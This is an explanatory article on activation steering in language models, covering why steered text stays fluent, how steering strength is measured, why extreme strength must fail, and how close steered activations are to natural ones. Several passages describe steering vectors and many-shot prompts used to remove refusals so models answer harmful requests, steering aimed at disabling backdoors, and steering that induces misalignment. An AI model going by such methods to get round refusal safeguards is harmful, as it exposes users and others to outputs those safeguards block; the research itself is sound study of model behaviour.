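# Why language models stay coherent under activation steering, and the passive-dynamics hypothesis

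## What is activation steering, and why is it surprising that the text stays readable?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Adding a vector that represents cheerfulness makes the output more cheerful, and subtracting it makes the output gloomier. Researchers use the technique to study how models represent concepts and to control traits such as tone, truthfulness or the tendency to refuse requests.

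At moderate steering strengths, the text usually stays readable, even though the altered states never occurred in training.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. This whole process is called a forward pass. To write text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and starts another pass.

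A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In the notation of Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, lightly adapted, layer $\ell$ makes a contribution $c_\ell$, and

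$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + c_\ell .$$

The contribution comes from two sublayers. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions. The feedforward sublayer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write out the order:

$$h' = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h')) .$$

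(Attention also takes in the normalised vectors of the earlier positions, which the formula leaves out.)

The normalisation step matters for steering. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Doubling every number in $h$ therefore leaves the sublayer's input unchanged, so the sublayers respond to the direction of the residual stream and not to its length. Some models, such as Gemma 2, also normalise the sublayers' outputs. The residual stream itself bypasses the normalisation, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, information that enters it persists unless a later layer deletes it.

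### Adding a vector, and where the vector comes from

The steering operation is one line. At some chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha v ,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ scales it. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered activation.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) got a usable $v$ from a single pair of prompts by subtracting the model's activation on "Hate" from its activation on "Love." Without steering, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever," which clashes with the prompt but is good English.

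One pair of prompts is a noisy basis for a vector, and later work mostly averages over many. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) applied such a mean difference directly to the residual stream, and this is still the textbook recipe in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026). The experimenter collects a set $D_+$ of texts that show some behaviour and a set $D_-$ of texts that do not, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one mean from the other:

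$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x) .$$

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels, and quirks of individual texts average out. This leaves the systematic difference between the sets, which is ideally only the behaviour. Sets typically contain a few hundred texts. For example, Vu and Nguyen used 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions to get a direction for refusal.

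In practice, a steering vector often contains more than the intended concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) skewed their data so that about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. They tested a close variant of the recipe that subtracts the mean over all concepts instead of the mean of one contrast set. The resulting vector lined up closely with the irrelevant topic (a cosine of 0.85), and its steering score fell by 46%. So when steered text gets worse, the cause may be unrelated content in the vector rather than the activation being unusual.

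Experimenters usually steer at one layer in the middle or later part of the network, and usually at every token position. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines the procedure recursively. Each new activation depends, through attention, on earlier activations that already contain the steering vector, and then the vector is added to it too.

### How strong is strong?

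The number $\alpha$ means little by itself. Turner and colleagues multiplied the raw difference between two activations, while other groups first rescale $v$ to length one, so the same $\alpha$ can be a nudge in one paper and a shove in another. Activations also get longer from layer to layer, as Vu and Nguyen show for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. The more useful quantity is the length of what the experimenter adds relative to the length of what was there:

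$$\rho = \frac{\alpha \lVert v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} .$$

Xenos and colleagues set the steering strength as a fraction of each token's activation length. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) does the same by adding $\alpha \lVert h \rVert$ times a unit vector to the activation $h$, so $\alpha$ is the ratio of the added vector's length to the activation's length.

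Since the sublayers respond to direction, it helps to express the ratio $\rho$ as an angle. If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, then $h$ and $\alpha v$ are the two shorter sides of a right triangle, and the steered activation is the hypotenuse. Steering therefore rotates the activation by $\arctan \rho$ and multiplies its length by $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$.

| Ratio $\rho$ | Angle turned | Length relative to the original |
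|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 |

In this case, adding the steering vector at any finite strength can't rotate the activation past 90 degrees, and each further unit of strength rotates it less than the one before.

Is the right angle a fair assumption? For random vectors it is excellent. Patrawala and colleagues note that the cosine between two independent random vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. With 4,096 dimensions the typical deviation is 1/64, or about one degree away from perpendicular. A steering vector computed from the model's own activations is not random, though, and may lean toward $h$ or away from it. If the cosine between them is $c$, the angle becomes

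$$\arctan\frac{\rho\sqrt{1-c^2}}{1+\rho c} .$$

At a ratio of 1, the turn falls to 36 degrees when the cosine is 0.3 and rises to 54 degrees when it is −0.3. The table therefore gives a rough estimate of the angle but doesn't replace measuring it.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, solve the reverse problem. They fix the cosine $\gamma$ that the steered activation should have with a steering vector of unit length, and compute the strength that each token needs:

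$$\alpha = \lVert h \rVert \left( \frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c \right) .$$

Their most extreme setting, $\gamma = 0.7$, works out at a ratio of about 1 for a token that starts perpendicular to the vector.

Aparin and Gaintseva also give a good reason to think in angles. They trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from activations. On the sentiment of film reviews in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a classifier given the full activation reached 92.5% accuracy. A classifier given only the direction reached 92.4%, and one given only the length reached 53.4%, close to guessing. The same pattern held across their seven models and four datasets. Length still has some influence, because the contributions of later layers turn a longer vector less. Length also varies between tokens. At the layer they steered, the lengths of activations during generation varied by 12.5% around their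 mean in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and by 21.1% in Gemma 2 9B, so a fixed $\alpha$ turns the activations of some tokens further than others within a single response.

### Three things that go by the name of robustness

People who call a model robust to steering may mean that the text stays fluent, that it stays on task, or that the output hardly changes. In practice, a model can meet one of these standards and fail another, so each needs its own measurement.

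**Fluency** asks whether the text is well-formed and makes sense. One common measure is perplexity, which rises as a text becomes harder for a language model to predict. If the model assigns probability $p_t$ to the token at position $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right) .$$

Turner and colleagues had a separate model measure the perplexity of steered text. A perplexity of 9 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones. Steering OPT, an older open model from Meta, away from toxic language raised perplexity from 8.9 to 13.8. In Llama 3, it rose only from 6.3 to 6.7.

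Aparin and Gaintseva instead compare the perplexity of the steered and unsteered models on 200 passages of Wikipedia text. This measures how much steering harms the prediction of ordinary human prose, but a model could do badly on it and still write fluent sentences. When perplexity is measured on generated text, bad writing can score well, because a phrase that repeats forever is very easy to predict.

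The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that grades the text according to written instructions. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a widely used steering benchmark, the judge gives separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for how well the text expresses the target concept, and for how well it relates to the instruction. The benchmark combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. Other judges mix these qualities in a single score. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), the judge rates coherence from 0 to 100. Under its instructions, a completely incorrect answer can still score 100, but only if it shows a clear understanding of the question. A fluent answer to some other question would therefore lose points, so "coherence" in one paper can be a stricter standard than "fluency" in another.

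**Staying on task** is harder than staying fluent. The love letter that followed "I hate you because" is fluent but fails as a continuation of that sentence. Researchers can use judge models to grade relevance to the instruction, and benchmarks with known answers to test whether the model keeps its knowledge and reasoning ability. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does both. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma 2 models, and tracks fluency, relevance, mathematics, factual knowledge and safety behaviour separately. Raising the steering strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more overall damage.

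Steering can also make a model better at its task. Lu and colleagues built a vector from the difference between a reasoning model's quick correct solutions to math problems and all its other attempts. They then had the model continue unfinished attempts from the latter group, on problems they hadn't used to build the vector. Steering raised the share that ended in a correct answer from 26.6% to 66.0%. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the layer and strength based on results on those same problems, but a gain that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering merely adds noise.

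**An unchanged output** is the strictest sense of the three, and the experimenter can check it without generating any text. Run the model twice on the same input, once with the added vector and once without, and compare the two probability distributions over the next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} ,$$

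where $w$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they separate. Lu and colleagues use a version of it to train an ordinary copy of a model to imitate a steered copy.

Successful steering must fail this last test, because a vector has to change the output probabilities to have any effect. A small KL divergence is evidence that the network absorbs a perturbation, but it doesn't explain the more puzzling case, in which a perturbation changes the output and the text stays fluent.

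### The puzzle

Steered text stays readable over a wide range of steering strengths, although it turns into gibberish at high enough ones. This readability is surprising because training adjusts the layers on activations that ordinary text produces, and steering gives them different ones. Mishra and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered activation, although it may still be close to many natural ones. The layers are nonlinear, and training doesn't directly constrain what they do with such inputs. The added vector also persists in the residual stream unless something removes it. Steering adds it again at every token, and attention spreads its effects to later positions, so one might expect errors to accumulate.

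Readable text is less surprising when the steering vector is the difference between two means of natural activations. Natural activations already vary along that direction, so a small step along it may produce an activation that is not very unusual. This is one reason experimenters also try random vectors, which don't represent any concept. But it doesn't obviously explain why text stays fluent after the activation is rotated by 45 degrees.

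Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that constraints built into the forward pass, which they call passive dynamics, move perturbed activations toward regions that produce coherent text. If so, the model needs no separate mechanism to detect the perturbation, because the layers' ordinary computation already counteracts it.

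The passive-dynamics hypothesis is about a single forward pass, from the layer where the steering vector is added to the next-token probabilities. A model can also recover over many tokens, by different means. Once the software has picked a token, the next pass starts from that token's ordinary embedding, however strange the activations that led to the choice. The model can then continue an odd phrase in a way that makes sense of it, or drop the subject and return to the question. A judge's fluency grade for a whole response reflects both processes. To isolate correction within a pass, an experimenter has to hold the text fixed and compare activations or next-token probabilities with and without the perturbation. Measuring recovery over many tokens requires letting the model keep writing, ideally with the steering switched off partway through.

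## How hard can a model be pushed before its text breaks down?

An experiment on GPT-2-XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, is early evidence that language models can tolerate large disturbances. Turner and colleagues made the model angrier by subtracting its activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger" and adding ten times the difference at layer 20. The scaled vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. If it was perpendicular to them, adding it turned them by about 84 degrees. The model produced an abusive rant that was still grammatical.

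### Random vectors in GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues tested whether any vector of that size would have left the grammar intact. They drew random numbers from a normal distribution and scaled them, position by position, to the length of the anger vector at a coefficient of 1. Over many runs this noise had little visible effect. For example, the model continued "I think you're" with "right. I'm just not sure how to get there" without the noise and "right. I'm just not sure how to make it work" with it. Noise ten times longer changed the outputs noticeably but left them about as coherent as before. They give no coherence score for this comparison, so the judgment of coherence rests on their reading of the samples.

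Turner and colleagues measured next-token probabilities across dozens of prompts and found that a random vector moved the output distribution further from the unmodified model's, in KL divergence, than the anger vector did. They take this as a sign that the anger vector has more targeted effects. It also means that some of the noise reached the output, so the text did not stay fluent simply because the network cancelled the noise.

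A third vector, the difference between the model's activations on a keyboard mash ("fdsajl; fs") and on blank space, disrupted the text at about the length at which random noise had done little. At a coefficient of 1,000, the model's output no longer followed English syntax. So a vector's length alone doesn't determine when the text breaks down. Arguably, this vector had its intended effect, since it steers toward gibberish.

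The experiment was gentler than it sounds, because the anger vector covered only two token positions near the start of the prompt. Every later token kept its ordinary embedding and was affected only through attention. When Turner and colleagues altered the last position of the prompt instead, the syntax reliably broke. Their sampling settings also helped keep the text coherent. They sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 30% of the probability, which keeps out most junk, and they penalised tokens that the text had already used, which discourages loops. The results with random vectors show that GPT-2-XL could write around a few badly corrupted positions. Most later experiments steer at every token of the response, which is a harder test.

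### Steering at every token

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) ran that harder test on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers built mean-difference vectors for six persona traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist character). They added each vector to the residual stream at every response token. In Llama they used layer 16 for every vector, and in Qwen they used layer 16 for hallucination and layer 20 for the rest. A judge model scored 200 responses per trait from 0 to 100 on both the trait and coherence, and the researchers averaged the scores over five runs.

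Coherence fell whether a trait was amplified or suppressed, but with amplification the text broke down at lower strengths and coherence fell more steeply. This held for all six personas in both models. Izawa and colleagues' explanation is that suppression pushes the model toward neutral answers, which it routinely produces, while amplification pushes it toward extreme answers, which it rarely produces. The scoring may exaggerate the gap for the hallucinating persona, because the judge deducts coherence points for hallucinations, which successful amplification makes more frequent, but this can't explain the same pattern in the humorous persona.

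Where the steering is applied also matters. Each attention sublayer consists of parallel units called heads, and Izawa and colleagues found three heads in one layer of each model, which they named Style Modulation Heads, that contribute most to all six personas. Steering only those heads produced more of the trait for the same loss of coherence. For the humorous persona in Qwen, they averaged the highest trait scores attainable at each coherence level from 80 upward and got 60.7 when steering the three heads, compared with 17.8 when steering the residual stream after the MLP. Much of the coherence loss is therefore not a necessary result of making the model funny. According to them, a vector taken from the residual stream carries a lot besides the trait, and strong steering amplifies all of it.

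*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) tests steering toward seven types of question. As the steering coefficient rose, the outputs matched the target better, while fluency stayed high at first and then dropped. For five of the seven targets, there was clearly an initial range in which the match improved with almost no loss of fluency.

Past that point, the model can lose coherence almost completely. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which used Qwen3.5 27B, only 63 of 313 responses scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence at a strength of 3. At a strength of 5, only 4 did, and the mean score was 4.3. These experiments added vectors at every layer from 0 to 15, and the effects accumulated, so a strength of 3 there is a far bigger push than a strength of 3 at a single layer. Curves of misalignment against steering strength are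 also easy to misread. The rate of misaligned answers was low under both weak and strong steering, but under strong steering it was low because the model had stopped producing answers.

Some evidence suggests that steering makes text much less coherent even at the strengths people actually use. Across all the trials in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covered five categories of behaviour, mean coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the topic was 44.0 under steering and roughly 80 under prompting. These averages don't show the strength at which text breaks down for each behaviour, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that steered text is fluent by default. Steered text is fluent only within a range of strengths, and the width of that range depends on the vector, the layer and the number of positions steered.

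### Why a knowledge test can miss the damage

Izawa and colleagues also gave their steered models MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Scores moved by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the models' written answers had already fallen apart. IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, declined modestly, and later than coherence did. Perplexity was no better a guide. In Qwen it worsened about equally in both directions, although coherence did not. (It isn't always so uninformative. On Qwen3.6 27B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose at high strengths in step with the judge's verdict when every token got the same push. Its two alternative methods, which shift activations in a more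 controlled way, avoided that rise.)

A different result comes from Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of edits to the model's internal features. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B 171 MMLU questions under 14 such requests, and had the models write out their reasoning before answering. This time accuracy fell along with coherence:

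| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Coherence (of 5), unsteered | Coherence, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 46.3% | 4.57 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 73.4% | 4.95 | 3.89 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Steering the 8B model to be concise left its accuracy at 60.8%, while steering it to be "educational" reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. When Sprejer and colleagues put the request in the prompt instead, neither accuracy nor coherence fell. The larger model did better under steering, but its size may not be the reason, because Auto Steer selects different features and strengths for each model.

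Part of the lost accuracy reflects incoherent writing rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it never stated an answer in the required form, and most such responses were incoherent. This suggests that the two results are compatible, because a model can still rank the right option first yet be unable to write a response that states it.

Sampling probably widens the gap. Izawa and colleagues ran MMLU with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but sampled the responses for the coherence test at a temperature of 1, which draws tokens according to their full probabilities. Suppose steering raises the chance of a junk token to 1% at each step. Greedy decoding will never pick one as long as some sensible token is more probable. With sampling, a one-token answer avoids junk 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer does so only 13% of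 the time ($0.99^{200}$), and each junk token becomes part of the context for the rest. A small amount of damage per forward pass can therefore ruin an essay without showing up in a multiple-choice score.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), when they tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage that steering did to written answers. They also found no single push that disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. Any claim that steering "preserves capabilities" therefore depends on whether the model was tested on writing long text.

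### What broken text looks like

The first signs of breakdown are easy to overlook. In one of Turner and colleagues' successful examples, a praise vector at a coefficient of 15 led GPT-2-XL to write "the other thing is, the other thing is that I'm going to," repeating a phrase before recovering. In more severe cases, the syntax fails but the text stays on topic. A wedding vector at a coefficient of 100 produced sentences about weddings interrupted by fragments such as "the being of it." Some vectors disrupt the text at much lower coefficients. The anger vector was still usable at 10, but a vector made from an instruction to scream after saying the word "goose" turned a passage about birds in New York's parks into "you're going to heeee-oh I'm gonna die" at only 7.

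The strongest steering settings in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* produced the same formatting marker over and over or nearly empty responses, leaving hardly any text to judge.

Another possible symptom is a switch into a different script, such as Chinese characters in an English answer, but only when the steering wasn't meant to change the language. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, deliberately steer Llama from English into Chinese.

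### Why extreme strength must fail

Whatever lets models tolerate moderate steering, it has to give out eventually, and for most current architectures one can show this with a short calculation. The sublayers receive a normalised vector, so what counts is the direction of $h + \alpha v$. Write $\hat v$ for the steering vector scaled to length one and $h_\perp$ for the part of $h$ perpendicular to it. For large $\alpha$,

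$$\frac{h+\alpha v}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert} \;=\; \hat v + \frac{h_\perp}{\alpha \lVert v\rVert} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right).$$

The first term is the same for every input. The activation's information about the context remains mainly in the second term, which halves whenever the strength doubles. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and ten times as long, the context supplies about a tenth of the length of the normalised input. If the vector is a hundred times as long, the context supplies about a hundredth. Turner and colleagues similarly estimated that their anger vector determined around 90% of the residual stream after normalisation. A network might still be able to use a contribution as small as a tenth.

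As steering strength increases, the activation's direction moves along an arc from $h$ toward $v$, and a stronger push can produce a different effect rather than more of the same one. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when scaled to four different lengths.

In the limit, the variety ends. The MLP is a continuous function, so its output settles on a constant:

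$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h+\alpha v)) \;\to\; \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(v)).$$

Attention does the same if the experimenter steers every position. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the current and earlier positions, with weights that sum to one. Once those vectors are all identical, the weights no longer matter, and the whole layer just adds a fixed vector $c$. Finlayson and colleagues mention this limit, $f(x) = x + c$, in a footnote about models that normalise the residual update. They first tried exploring activation space along straight lines, but the far ends behaved this way, so they switched to circles, on which the activation vector's length stays constant.

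The next layer can't undo the problem. Normalised inputs have limited length, so each layer's contribution $c_k$ has a maximum size that doesn't depend on $\alpha$. For steering at layer $\ell$ in a model with $L$ layers, the final activation is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \alpha v + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} c_k ,$$

and as $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha v$ outweighs everything else in the sum. Models normalise once more before the unembedding step, so the scores for the next token also approach fixed values. With every position steered, the model ends up with one probability distribution over the vocabulary, whatever the prompt was and whatever it has written so far. Text drawn from such a distribution can't be coherent, since coherent text requires each word to depend on the ones before. (If the prompt's own positions stay unsteered, as in the experiments of Izawa and colleagues, attention can still bring in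 some information from them, and the output need not become completely constant.)

This limit may explain the repetitive text that experimenters see, but that is an inference. If the next-token distribution is constant, greedy decoding repeats one token forever, and sampling produces a random mix of the likely tokens. If the most likely token is the one that ends the response, the output is empty or nearly so. Repeated markers and near-empty outputs fit these predictions. But unsteered models also fall into loops, and the wedding text at a coefficient of 100 still had recognisable sentences, so most observed breakdown probably starts well before the limit and for other reasons. One could test whether the limit is responsible by comparing the next-token distributions after unrelated prompts as the steering strength increases. If it is, the KL divergence between them should shrink toward zero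 as the text collapses.

The calculation also doesn't predict the strength at which a given model fails. Activations grow from layer to layer, so a vector that dominates at layer 16 may be a modest part of the total by the last layer. The calculation does set a limit on correction of any kind, because the remaining layers can add only a limited amount, and a long enough steering vector exceeds all of it. In models of this design, Finlayson and colleagues' suggestion that a model is "virtually guaranteed to produce a coherent continuation under almost any input" can be true only for perturbations up to some finite length.

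## Does steered text stay fluent only while activations stay close to normal ones?

A simple explanation for the limits of steering is that text stays fluent while the steered activation resembles natural ones, and breaks down once it doesn't. The evidence is mixed and depends heavily on how resemblance is defined. Fluency certainly doesn't require an exact match with the activation of some real prompt, because steered activations almost never have one, even when the text is fluent.

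### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

Mishra and colleagues asked whether any prompt could put a model into the same internal state as steering does. Suppose an experimenter steers the model on a prompt $s$, and $s'$ is another prompt that might reproduce the result. Write $F(s;\Theta)$ for the activation that a model with weights $\Theta$ produces at a chosen layer and position, and $v(\Theta)$ for a mean-difference vector computed from the same model, with the steering strength already included. The squared distance

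$$g(\Theta) = \lVert F(s';\Theta) - F(s;\Theta) - v(\Theta) \rVert^2$$

is zero exactly when $s'$ reproduces the steered activation.

The proof treats $g$ as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. (This requires a smooth activation function in the MLP, such as GELU. ReLU, which OPT uses, doesn't qualify because it has a kink at zero.) A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly drawn weights land in such a set with probability zero. So it is enough to find one choice of weights for which $g$ is positive.

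Mishra and colleagues construct such weights by hand. If $s$ and $s'$ have different lengths, they set everything to zero except the position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text. The activation then depends only on the length of the prompt, and the steering vector is a mix of position embeddings. Adding this vector to the activation of $s$ could produce the activation of $s'$ only if every text in $D_+$ had the length of $s'$ and every text in $D_-$ had the length of $s$, which they rule out by assuming that the lengths vary. For prompts of equal length, they use similar constructions based on the tokens and assume that no position holds the same token in every text of a set.

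The theorem applies to models with random weights. To extend it to trained models, Mishra and colleagues use a result by Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and still do after a finite number of training steps. Mishra and colleagues also prove a version for random steering vectors. Even a vector designed to produce a match at one position almost surely fails to produce one at the next.

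The proof as written doesn't quite fit the chat models that people steer. Chat software wraps every prompt in the same template, so all texts in a set share some tokens. Llama, Qwen and Gemma also encode position inside attention instead of adding position embeddings. Neither gap looks serious, because the proof needs only one suitable choice of weights, and shared tokens tend to cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Mishra and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of Llama with weights rounded to 4 bits and still found no matches.

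### Why an exact match is the wrong standard

A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a context window of 128,000 tokens accepts a huge but finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite set of activations. That set has zero volume in a 4,096-dimensional space. If someone adds a random vector a billionth as long as the activation, the result differs from every activation a prompt can produce with probability one, yet no reader could detect the change in the text. The theorem therefore applies to harmless and destructive nudges alike, and it sets no minimum distance between a steered activation and the nearest natural one. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

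The paper's own samples show how little the theorem implies about fluency. Steered with an "evil" persona vector at a strength of 1, Llama 3.2 1B gave career advice in readable English, including not to "waste your time on mediocre people." At a strength of 2, both this model and Gemma 3 1B produced what the paper calls "garbage." The theorem applies equally to both strengths. The readable sample does show that a model can write fluently from a state that no prompt produces.

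They also searched for matching prompts in three small models, using the persona vector and a vector for refusal, with ten test prompts for each. One search used SipIt, an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt from its activations. At each position, it tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one that gives the right activation. SipIt recovered every prompt from unsteered activations, with the correct token's activation at a distance of about zero from the target. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because even the nearest token's activation was clearly separated from the steered one.

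When they kept the nearest token anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths. They take this to mean that steered activations remain close to the original ones, but that doesn't follow. At the steered layer, the distance from the steered activation $h+\alpha v$ back to $h$ is simply $\alpha\lVert v\rVert$, which the experimenter chose. Another token's activation $h'$ is nearer only if

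$$2\alpha\, v\cdot(h'-h) > \lVert h'-h\rVert^2 .$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to the differences between tokens, the original token stays the nearest one however far steering moves the activation along $v$.

In the other search, the researchers put up to 64 harmful questions with compliant answers before the test question, a known way to make models stop refusing. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often complied, as it does under steering. But its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and the distance grew as the researchers added more. In the other models, the distance grew only slightly. Even when Llama copied a steered answer word for word on request, its activations didn't match the steered ones. Similar or identical text can evidently come from quite different activations, which is a reason to doubt that fluency depends on reaching one particular kind of state.

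### Steering within a normal range

A weaker, statistical standard might count an activation as normal if it falls within the range where natural activations usually lie. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method that pushes each token's activation as far as possible without leaving that range.

They first record activations at the last token of prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour, and of prompts on which it doesn't. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which these activations vary most, and they keep just enough directions to account for 40% of the variance. In this smaller space, let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the activations that go with the behaviour. The Mahalanobis distance

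$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

measures how far a point lies from the mean, relative to how much the data vary in each direction. The cutoff $\varepsilon$ is the distance within which 95% of those activations fall. At each token, the steering strength is the largest $\alpha$ for which

$$d(\mathrm{PCA}(h+\alpha v)) \le \varepsilon .$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in $\alpha$, which the method can solve exactly. If no $\alpha$ brings the activation inside the cutoff, the method uses the one that brings it closest. It steers only at layers where the steering vector separates the two groups of prompts well.

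Suppose activations have one dimension, their mean is 10, the cutoff is 4 on either side, and the steering vector moves an activation by 6 per unit of strength. A token at 4 gets a strength of 1.67, which moves it to 14. A token at 13 gets 0.17, and a token at 16 gets −0.33, which moves it back to 14.

Vogels and colleagues compared this with two fixed strengths and with MERA, which pushes each token until its projection onto the steering vector reaches a set target. They tested six models on three open-ended tasks. The success score in the table is the share of unaligned answers that steering corrected. It is negative when steering spoiled more answers than it corrected.

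| Method | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

MERA's high average perplexity comes mainly from the refusal task, where the goal was to make the model answer harmful requests. On that task, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 27.5 with MERA, compared with 5.4 with In-Distribution Steering. Gemma 2 2B steered with MERA produced little more than the word "here" repeated.

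Vogels and colleagues argue that MERA collapsed because strong, repeated pushes drove the activations out of distribution. This is plausible, but they report MERA's steering strengths, not how far its activations ended up from the natural range. Strength alone doesn't explain the collapse. In Gemma 2 2B, MERA's average strength was 0.28 on both the refusal task and a task about short-sighted choices, but its perplexity was 18.1 on the first and 3.9 on the second. This difference is consistent with their explanation, but also with some vectors doing more damage than others, or with MERA's target being badly set, since they had calibrated it on a dataset of spam text messages.

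The fixed strengths, which involve no check on the distribution, had the lowest average perplexity. They usually also steered less successfully, so the comparison isn't like for like. But on the refusal task in Gemma 2 2B, a fixed strength of 1 matched the success of In-Distribution Steering (0.93 against 0.92) at a lower perplexity (6.9 against 7.9). A more direct test would be to vary only the cutoff $\varepsilon$ and measure perplexity. Vogels and colleagues varied the cutoff and found that loosening it slightly improved steering success, but they don't report the effect on perplexity. So their results show an association between strong pushes and collapse, but don't isolate distance from the natural range as the cause.

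Their definition of normal is also loose. It ignores directions that hold 60% of the variance, and it is based on activations at the last token of the prompt, although the method also steers the tokens of the response.

### Leaving most tokens alone

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares three ways of using the same steering vector. It tests how well each restores honesty or compassion in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B under a malicious system prompt instructing them to be dishonest or dismissive.

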